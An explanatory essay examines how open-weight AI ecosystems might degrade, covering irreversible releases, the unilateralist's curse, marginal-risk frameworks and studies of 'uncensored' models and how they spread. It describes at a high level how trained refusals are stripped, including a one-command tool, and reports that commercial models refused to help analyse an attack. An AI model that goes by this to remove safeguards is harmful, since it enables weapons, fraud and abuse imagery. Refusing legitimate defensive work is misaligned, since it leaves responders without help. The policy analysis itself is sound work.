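# How open, multi-developer AI ecosystems could degrade over time

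## What an open AI ecosystem is and what its degradation would mean

An open AI ecosystem is the network of people and organisations who publish, modify, host and use AI models that anyone can download. It includes thousands of developers, from large companies to individual hobbyists. Some researchers argue that such an ecosystem tends to degrade even if most participants mean well, in that its safeguards weaken, its models become harder to trace, and fewer people are accountable for harm. Others think that an open ecosystem corrects its own faults and that closing it would do more damage than leaving it open.

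### The basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so customers have to send their requests to servers the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares such a model to a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". Open-source AI is a stricter category, in which the developer also releases the code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild the model. Journalists often confuse the two, and most well-known downloadable models are only open-weight.

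Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. Compression narrows this difference by storing each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the file but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A company might fine-tune a model on its own support tickets, while another user might fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The original is called the base model, and any fine-tuned, merged or compressed version is a derivative. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 200,000 derivatives, according to Just Security.

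A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, so that the model declines certain requests, and place others around the model, such as content filters, monitoring and account bans. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch off the filters. Enough fine-tuning on enough data also undoes any model's trained refusals.

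### From developer to user

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists its weights as unrestricted. Before the release, Moonshot controlled the training data, which requests the model refused, the licence and the decision to publish. Afterwards it could still monitor traffic on its own paid service, but not what anyone did with a private copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what a developer gives up at release, including the ability to detect misuse, repair safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model. The post also lists benefits for users, who can keep their data private, adapt the model, and build on a version that no provider can change or retire.

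The weights then go to a host. Hugging Face, the main repository, can see who uploaded a file, how often people download it and any description the uploader wrote. It can take down the page, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Other hosts run models on their own machines for paying customers, as Fireworks does with Kimi K2.5. They can cut off an account and, where their contracts allow it, inspect the traffic. But the customer can move to another host or run the model on their own machine.

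Anysphere, the company behind the coding platform Cursor, fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 and sold the result as its own model, Composer 2. A fine-tuner has the base model's weights but usually not its training data, so it can test for inherited behaviour but can't trace that behaviour to its source. It also decides whether to name the base model. In 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated Anysphere and two other companies. According to the committees' findings, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the origin of Composer 2 became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

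Anysphere kept control of Composer 2. The same base model could equally pass to a redistributor, someone who repackages another developer's model, usually compressing it to run on ordinary hardware. Redistributors receive a model file and perhaps a page of documentation. Nothing technical forces them to check whether the model still refuses what it did before compression, or to pass on any warning the developer attached.

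The application builder comes next and decides what the model can access. Cursor, for example, lets its models edit files and run commands as AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools with limited human supervision. The builder sees requests and outputs and can add safeguards around them. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that the delivery company DoorDash told the House committees it treats "model inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted" and validates model files with cryptographic hashes. Checking hashes is sensible, but it only confirms that the company has the file it meant to download and can't show what training put into that file.

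The user, finally, sees a product name and a text box.

### How far behind, and how widely used

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. This lag is usually measured by taking an open model's score and finding how long before its release the closed frontier reached that score. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also includes an October 2025 estimate of around three months, and an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. These estimates are imprecise. Epoch's interval for the open model Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159 points, which includes its central estimate for GPT-5.5, so a change from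 three months to four means very little.

AISI measured the lag in one domain, cyber attack, by testing two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro like one released five months before. AISI also ran both through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. These results give the headline lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. V4-Pro did worse on the simulated attack, falling below a seven-month-old closed model that was not at the frontier when it came out, so the headline range applies only to GLM-5.2.

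It is unclear whether the gap is closing. It narrowed on AISI's tests, but Epoch, which uses different tests, estimated in October 2026 that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capability. A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability when the frontier jumps, as it did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jumps. According to the House committees, an American developer had reported by September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The developer is a competitor and the committees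 are arguing for a position, but the claim is roughly in line with a lag of five to seven months.

The committees' joint report of November 2026 is the fullest source on adoption. The committees found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning at least $5,000 each in computing and serving costs. The committees describe the three companies they examined as illustrations, and they spent seven months on document requests and briefings to learn this much about them.

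Price explains a good part of the appeal. According to Uren, the committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token, the fragment of text by which providers bill. The gap varies by model. AISI's long cyber runs cost roughly $85 each on Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on V4-Pro.

The committees also used data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60 percent of American token requests there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) puts the Chinese share of US companies' tokens at about 60 percent in July, up from less than 10 percent a year earlier. The committees warned that router data could "drastically understate" real use, because a company that runs downloaded weights on its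 own machines never appears in the billing records.

Router data can also mislead in the other direction. Developers who use routers often shop around on price, and large customers with direct contracts at OpenAI or Anthropic may not appear in the data. Token counts also don't measure revenue. Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's account that is enthusiastic about the shift, reports that Anthropic and Google still earn premium revenue per token. Airbnb told CNBC that its AI "primarily runs on U.S.-native models" and that its use of Chinese ones is "limited" (quoted in Cheng (2026), *China's cheap AI flood*). The 60 percent figure is therefore good evidence of rapid change among price-sensitive developers, but poor evidence of the share across all American AI use, which nobody knows.

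### Risky now, or getting worse

The claim that open models carry risk today is different from the claim that an open ecosystem is degrading. Casper and colleagues make a thorough case for the first, noting that users can disable external safeguards and tamper with internal ones, copies spread irreversibly, no one can monitor them centrally, supply chains are long, and real-world use is hard to track. All of that could be true of an ecosystem whose risk stays constant or slowly falls.

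The dynamic claim is that the ecosystem gets worse through its own workings. Ordinary decisions by developers, hosts and users in one round leave the next round with weaker safeguards, poorer records or more harm, and the decline lasts. This is harder to establish because it requires measurements over time and evidence of a cause inside the ecosystem. Harm could rise without any such feedback if models became more capable while everything else stayed the same. Assessing each release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow, does little to test the dynamic claim, because the claim concerns the whole sequence of releases.

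Counts of models without safeguards illustrate the difficulty. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" (a term for models whose refusals someone has removed) returned some 7,000 models. CBS News later found more than 8,000 for "abliterated" alone. The searches differ, so the two figures do not show a trend. Even if the searches matched, interpreting an increase would require knowing how much the whole catalogue had grown and how many people run these models.

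Four indicators would do better, provided somebody measured them the same way year after year.

The strength of safeguards is the easiest to test. Testers can measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how much it costs to make it stop refusing. The House committees report that Zhipu's newest open model refused roughly 95 percent of harmful requests before tampering and 3 to 6 percent after, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Results for a single model support the static claim. Degradation would mean that the cost of tampering or the initial refusal rate falls from one generation of models to the next.

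Traceability means being able to tell which base model a deployed model came from and who has changed it since. The committees observe that a model can be adapted, renamed and built into other products without any disclosure of its origin, and Composer 2 is an example. A usable measure would be the share of deployed models whose ancestry an outsider can reconstruct.

Accountability for harm also matters, and it depends on whether an injured person can find someone who had both the duty and the means to prevent the injury. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with any Chinese developer or had paid one, so in these cases no seller is accountable for the model. The company that deploys the model may still be responsible, which is enough as long as that company can be identified and is able to pay.

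Harm is the indicator that ultimately matters, and it is the hardest of the four to attribute. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The House committees cite breaches at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. In such a case, no one knows what the attacker would have done without the tool. The indicators can also diverge. For example, safeguards might weaken for years while harm stays flat because defenders improve faster.

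Six mechanisms could push these indicators in the wrong direction, and none of them requires most participants to act in bad faith:

- Developers cannot recall published weights, so every mistake in a release stays in circulation.
- People alter and recopy models beyond the reach of the original developer, and the safeguards drop out along the way.
- Developers who compete for users gain by loosening their safeguards, while much of the cost is an externality, meaning that it falls on people who took no part in the decision.
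- Each handover in the supply chain loses some information about the model and blurs who is responsible for it.
- AI agents from many developers interact in marketplaces and networks, where failures can arise that no single developer tested for.
- Selection, a change in a population because some variants are copied more often than others, can favour models that spread well over models that behave well.

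## Releases that cannot be taken back

Permanent mistakes matter more if they are common. A simple argument suggests that mistaken releases will be common even among careful, well-meaning developers.

### The most optimistic developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when each of several parties can take a step that affects everyone, and each decides alone. Their estimates of the step's value will differ by chance. Most may well recognize a bad step, but it goes ahead as soon as one party overestimates its value by enough, even if the average estimate is accurate. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize.

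Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and one of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it. Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought a few rabbits would do little harm, imported a dozen or two in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

To see how strong the effect is, let p be the probability that any one developer wrongly judges a harmful release to be worthwhile. That developer holds back with probability 1 − p. If N developers judge independently, they all hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them releases is

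1 − (1 − p)^N

If each developer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to release, the chance that at least one does so is about 64 percent with 20 developers and about 92 percent with 50. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), proves that this chance approaches certainty as the number of developers grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong anyone can be.

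Nobody has measured p for model releases, so the 5 percent is only an illustration. N is also easy to overstate, because for any given dangerous capability it should include only the developers who have a model with that capability and could release it, not all the thousands who publish models.

The formula also assumes that developers err independently, when in practice they read the same papers and run many of the same tests. Suppose that with probability c they all rely on one shared judgment, and otherwise each judges alone. The chance of a release becomes

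c·p + (1 − c)·[1 − (1 − p)^N]

With c at one half, the figure falls from 64 to 35 percent for 20 developers, and from 92 to 49 percent for 50. If developers always share one judgment, it is 5 percent regardless of how many there are. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of developers who get it wrong, which is still N × p, but it groups the errors into fewer, larger clusters. This is an improvement because one release is enough to make a capability public. The improvement disappears if the shared judgment is skewed, for example because a standard test misses a dangerous ability, which raises p for everyone.

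Developers who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by estimating what a release would be worth if everyone else had considered it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the best policy for four parties is to act only when their own estimate is one standard deviation above zero, rather than merely positive. For a step whose true value is one standard deviation below zero, this cuts the chance of a mistake from about 50 percent to about 9. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw that applies to all agents. That is fair, but the correction only works if the most optimistic developer, who is least likely to see the need for it, applies it too.

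Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a harder objection, that much historical progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would probably have voted against it. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone did some good. A critic gives that concession much more weight in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*.

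The objection has some merit for AI. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue for withholding some future models but accept that open-sourcing has so far brought substantial net benefits. The unilateralist's curse applies only to releases that are actually harmful. If nearly all releases are good, having many independent developers is an advantage, because a good model comes out even if only one of them is willing to release it.

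Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If 20 reviewers each hold a veto, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial release, they will block it 64 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. A licensing scheme that gave every interested agency a veto would replace the risk of harmful releases with the risk of blocking beneficial ones. A majority vote works better than letting any one party release a model or any one party block it, because it follows the middle judgment, but a developer that expects to lose the vote has little reason to take part.

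### Why mistakes accumulate

The curse is milder when someone can undo the step, although undoing it takes resources and the damage may come before anyone notices. Developers can't undo the release of open weights because they can't recall copies that others have downloaded. A restricted release may not stay restricted either. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) cite the case of Meta's LLaMA 1 in March 2023 to show how hard it is to enforce limits on who may use a model.

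Patching an open model does not remove the flawed version from circulation. Seger and colleagues observe that a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and that people who exploit a flaw have a reason to keep the old one. By contrast, when a company fixes a model on its own servers, every customer gets the fix at once.

Being unable to withdraw releases makes a large difference over several years. If an ecosystem produces two mistaken releases a year and developers can withdraw half of the outstanding mistakes each year, the number in circulation never goes above four. If they can withdraw none, it reaches 20 after a decade and keeps growing. Corrections don't build up in the same way, because each one protects only the people who adopt it.

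A count of mistakes is a poor measure of danger, though, because the weights stay the same while everything around them changes.

Some of those changes make an old model more dangerous. Users find new ways to strip its safeguards. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes work on protecting open models from biological misuse as "largely a cat-and-mouse game", with new attacks following each new defence. A model that withstood every known attack on the day of its release may not withstand next year's, and its developer can't strengthen the copies already released. Hardware also gets cheaper, and programmers write software that lets an old model use tools it could not use before. Developers can anticipate only some of these changes when they test a model before release.

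Other changes make an old model safer. A model that is good at finding flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as defenders fix those flaws. Seger and colleagues expect that some models too risky to publish at first may become safe to publish later, as society's defences improve. The essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies a similar idea to the danger of an AI takeover. It estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open model, and argues that if the closed models are safe, they will have those six months to warn people and help them prepare. It treats deliberate misuse by humans as more troubling. The six months also help only if defenders can finish their work in that time.

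Kapoor and colleagues expect people to keep using already released image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, even if later models have strong safeguards. The people targeted have no equivalent of a software update to protect them.

### The marginal-risk test

Whether a release was a mistake depends partly on what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step framework for assessing this and applied it to two kinds of misuse as they stood in February 2024.

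| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Altered sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat, including who would act and how | Individual hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Establish the existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
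| 3. Establish the existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own scans | Platforms can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Models fine-tuned on one person, easy for non-experts to use, with documented victims |
| 5. Judge how easily defences can adapt | Fairly easily, since defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | With difficulty, since many models run on a phone or laptop |
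| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them | Misuse of existing models continues whatever later models do |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology, to be low for finding software flaws to exploit and considerable for making non-consensual intimate images. The paper also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its risk framework and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six had not shown that open models increased the risks they studied, though the risks may still be large.

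The result for software flaws shows how quickly such a judgment can become outdated. The entry for evidence of marginal risk would need rechecking after the South Korean bank breaches of 2026.

Releasing a model adds little risk if a close substitute is already free to download. For example, before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical know-how and troubleshooting involved in biological work. The model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But two open models that were already available, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, performed about as well. On that test, the release was only a small step beyond what was already available, though it would have been a large one if there had been no other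 open models.

The assessment depends heavily on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including hypothetical ones. They warn against treating a closed release as automatically safe, since people can also get round the safeguards on hosted models. Their framework doesn't settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

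### Whom withholding delays

The framework asks what a release adds for society as a whole. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks the question separately for each group of users, with a mathematical model of a laboratory that already holds a model useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory has four options:

- keep the model under controlled access, for instance on its own servers;
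- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later;
- publish the weights with safeguards;
- publish them with minimal restrictions.

Commey ranks these options by their value to society, meaning benefits minus harm over time, and does not count the laboratory's profits.

Three groups use the capability. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds its model. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's outputs, buy access through an intermediary, or use a rival's release. Opportunistic adversaries lack those means and act mainly when access is easy. Defenders are spread across many organisations and have fewer routes to a substitute than a state agency does.

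The key variable is how quickly a group finds an adequate substitute for the withheld model. What counts as adequate depends on the task. A model may match the withheld one at finding software flaws and still be an inadequate substitute for carrying out an intrusion. Commey gives each group a rate, λ, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. His baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Other variables cover how useful the model is to each side, how many defenders each policy reaches, how fast they turn access into working protection, how much opportunistic misuse there is, and how much harm results from being unable to recall a release.

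His main condition follows from a short calculation. If the laboratory withholds the model, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). An immediate release would have given the group the model, so the expected capability it adds at that date is

q × e^(−λt)

where q is the model's usefulness to that group. After one year at the baseline rates, e^(−λt) is about 0.39 for the adversaries and 0.50 for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds more to the defenders, because more of them would otherwise have gone without. Put the other way round, withholding delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers whenever the attackers find substitutes faster, that is, whenever λ is higher for the attackers.

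Commey stresses that this doesn't make release the better choice. Opportunistic adversaries have almost no substitutes, so a release gives them nearly the full capability. The comparison between the other two groups can also reverse. In one of his examples, the defender finds substitutes much faster, and release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversary as to the defender. In another, the adversary finds substitutes faster but gets five times as much use out of the model, so it again gains more from release than the defender.

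Early access to a model helps a defender only if the defender finds the flaws, writes fixes and installs them before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If this deployment takes two years on average and the adversary needs three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds about 11 percent of the time, and extending it makes almost no difference. At the baseline rates, where deployment takes under five months on average, the same head start succeeds about 70 percent of the time.

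Commey then computed the best policy for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publishing with safeguards came first in 43.6 percent of them, the head start for defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These shares depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access came first almost as often as publishing with safeguards (32.3 versus 33.4 percent).

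In the model, the case for withholding a release depends more on how much casual misuse it would enable than on how fast a state could find an alternative. The share for controlled access rises from 2.5 percent in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2 percent in the highest. It falls from 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter of the range for adversaries' substitution to 12.9 percent in the fastest.

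All of these inputs are illustrative. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that the model needs, including the time sophisticated actors take to find a substitute and the number of attackers whom only a public release would enable. Individual cases show that the effects are real but not how large they are. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, restrictions on commercial models hindered the response team, which turned to a self-hosted GLM 5.2 when those models refused to analyse the attacker's commands. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, for its open-weight Kimi K3, so a small hospital gains little from weights that a state agency could run immediately.

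### Where the substitute argument becomes circular

Commey counts rival releases among the substitutes, which is right for one developer deciding alone. If a comparable foreign model will be out in six months, withholding a model delays anyone who can use the foreign one by at most six months. But the foreign developer can reason the same way. Each then publishes because it expects the other to, which makes the belief that withholding is futile partly self-fulfilling.

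The same thing happens over a series of releases. Compared with DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, gpt-oss looked like a small step, and the next developer could then include gpt-oss in its own comparison. If each release added only 2 percent to the harm that people could do with the models already public, each would look minor in a marginal-risk assessment, but 20 in a row would add nearly 50 percent.

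This also strengthens the unilateralist's curse. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, a developer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly publishing when a release's true value is about 1.6 standard deviations below zero. Suppose one of 20 developers publishes anyway, and this halves the net harm a second release would do. Each remaining developer's chance of wrongly publishing rises from 5 to about 21 percent, and if the other 19 judge independently, another release is almost certain. The second mistake does less harm than the first, but if each new model is also somewhat more capable than the last, a series of irreversible steps that each look minor can change the ecosystem a great deal. The claim that the ecosystem degrades over time depends on this kind of feedback, but nobody has measured how strong it is among real developers.

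The argument is circular when it relies on substitutes that developers merely expect, because those expectations depend on what developers believe about one another. This problem doesn't arise if an equivalent model is already public, or if a hostile state has already built or stolen one. Withholding a model doesn't deprive such a state of anything, and Commey finds that control is worthwhile in that case only if the other misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

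Rival open releases also can't by themselves meet Commey's main condition, that attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, if both groups can use the released models equally well. Commey assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently, but a rival's published weights become available to both on the same day and so add the same amount to both rates. For withholding to delay defenders more, attackers need routes that defenders lack, such as theft, or something such as hardware costs or a legal restriction has to keep defenders from using the rival's model.

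Developers could break the circle by comparing each release with both what is public now and what was public on a fixed earlier date. The first comparison shows how much difference the release itself makes, and the second shows the combined effect of all releases since that date, though a developer that wants to publish has little reason to report the second.

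## How altered copies spread beyond the developer's reach

A developer who can't recall a model also can't stop other people from removing its trained refusals and publishing the result. One altered copy on one person's computer changes little, so the effect on the ecosystem depends on how widely people share such copies and what they do with them.

### Who makes the copies and who spreads them

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces these copies from their makers to the applications that use them. 10a Labs, an AI security company, searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 known prolific producers. The search and collection yielded 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages on which people publish model files, dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 sorted the candidates and rejected 30 percent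 as false hits. Of the 12,360 that remained, 3,471 held original models, whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and 8,164 held compressed redistributions of such models. The rest were merged models and datasets.

The people who produce altered models are mostly not the ones who redistribute them. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 percent of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61 percent) published only one altered model. Redistribution is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 percent of the compressed copies. The largest published 2,905, runs a partly automated process and takes requests from the public. The second largest picked out models whose descriptions advertised missing safeguards. The third belongs to a student who had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, about 6 percent of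 them altered. The student could have spread those without wanting unsafe models in circulation, simply by compressing nearly everything.

Redistributors repackaged each original 2.4 times on average. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the other originals averaged just under two.

These copies remain if a host deletes the original page. Each is a working model that runs without the original and is stored under someone else's account, often in another format and sometimes with another host. After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest redistributor's account disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs says that the account's 936 redistributions survive as further copies elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. It also calls redistribution the narrowest point in the system, because action against three accounts would affect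 half of the compressed copies, at least until other people took over the work.

These counts are rough. They refer to repositories, so if five people repackage one altered model, the total rises by five without any new ability being added. A keyword search finds only the models that people advertise as altered, and nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgment. Models labeled "uncensored" also don't always comply with unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which they complied with 74 percent of them.

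### The jump after automation

Until late 2025, removing a model's safeguards required a working knowledge of its internals. Then someone published a program that reduced the job to a single command. Producers published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the program's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. People who used the program were also less likely to stop after one model.

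The program accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, other methods produced about 155 models a month, well above the old rate of 89. Either something else was also driving growth, or some producers used the program without mentioning it. The second explanation is plausible, because 38 percent of all originals did not show which tool had made them. The data may also exaggerate the growth somewhat, since 10a Labs could count only what was still online, and older repositories have had more time to disappear. But neither gradual deletion nor the steady growth of Hugging Face's catalogue would produce a sudden jump in November 2025.

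This is some of the better evidence that the strength of safeguards, one of the four indicators, has declined over time. The program simultaneously made safeguards easier to strip from many open models, including some that developers had published long before it existed.

Other counts are consistent with this but harder to compare. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, reported over 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, used a much broader search in late September 2026 and found more than 29,000 repositories on the site that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards.

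According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism also found that altered versions of popular open models appear online less than three days after release, and within a day for one Alibaba model. Once the program and the redistributors are in place, each new release can be altered and shared in the same way with little extra work.

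### Why installation matters more than supply

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software, for applications built on altered models. From 44,705 candidates, it identified 1,643 that use such a model, recommend one or select one by default. Developers were creating about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

Growth in applications picked up in mid-2025, several months before the jump in production of altered models, so that jump did not start it. By then, a registry of ready-to-run models had matured, and developers could install one with a single command. Of the applications, 43 percent mention that registry in their documentation, while 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. A single family of altered models powers 30 percent of the applications, mainly because the registry offers it by default.

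This makes sense because someone building an application needs only one model that works. Once a few are available, another thousand uploads make no difference to them, whereas easier installation saves every builder work. The number of altered models and their actual use can therefore rise independently. Still, 10a Labs is inferring a cause from timing, and growing interest in AI applications of every kind could explain part of the rise.

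Businesses use the same channels as hobbyists. One paid AI service commissioned its own altered model from a well-known producer, and redistributors then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 75 percent ambiguous. The largest category overall was general chatbots, at 37 percent, followed by cybersecurity tools and document processing at 16 percent each. Together, the applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks, or roughly seven each, so many are probably personal projects that hardly anyone else has run. Publishing a hacking tool shows intent, but the study does not report how many victims there were.

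### What altered text models will answer

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, another AI security company, tested altered models. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, which reprints the Financial Times report, describes an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 that answered a question about releasing chlorine gas in a crowded indoor space, wrote code to steal credit card details, and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The Financial Times itself also removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered a question about the lethal dose of ricin, which the original had refused to discuss.

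The program's creator told the newspaper that, by his own count, people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. 10a Labs, using data that end about two months earlier, found about that many altered models made by all methods combined, excluding repackaged copies. His count may include such copies, or 10a Labs may have missed many models. Google replied that this is a known problem for all open models and that it evaluates its own models before launch.

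The Financial Times report doesn't establish whether the answers were correct, or whether they gave a reader anything that a library wouldn't. Tech Against Terrorism's much larger test has the same limit, because it measured whether a model supplied what the user asked for, but not whether the user could act on it. Its researchers gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make, and scored each model out of 100 for how consistently it refused. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before alteration and about 3 after, and every altered model failed. Unaltered open models scored about as well as closed ones.

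Removing a model's refusals adds less risk than the fall in scores from 97 to 3 suggests, at least for a user who is willing to lie, because refusals were already unreliable. Three in five of all the models failed the test, including many that nobody had altered. An open-weight model helped at least seven times as often when the testers claimed to be researchers instead of terrorists. In an earlier pilot of the same benchmark, reported in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), almost a third of responses gave meaningful help despite the models' safeguards.

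Alteration also has legitimate uses. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that an altered model is not necessarily harmful, because refusals also block useful work, as his company found after the July break-in. Police can use altered models to simulate attacks, and security researchers need models that will discuss malware.

Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. WXXI News found only anecdotes, including one about a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model. This evidence of misuse is weak, but misuse on private machines would leave little trace.

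### Image models and their victims

The harm from altered image models is well documented. The alteration usually adds the likeness of a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied downloadable models of this kind on Hugging Face and Civitai, a host popular with people who make image models. On Civitai they found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making such a model can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a home computer.

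Hawkins and colleagues then labelled 15,349 models by hand, all derived from two popular open families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 were built to depict identifiable people, and 96 percent of those targeted women. None of the model descriptions the researchers examined mentioned the person's consent. Many models carried tags or descriptions that hinted at sexual use, although Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people.

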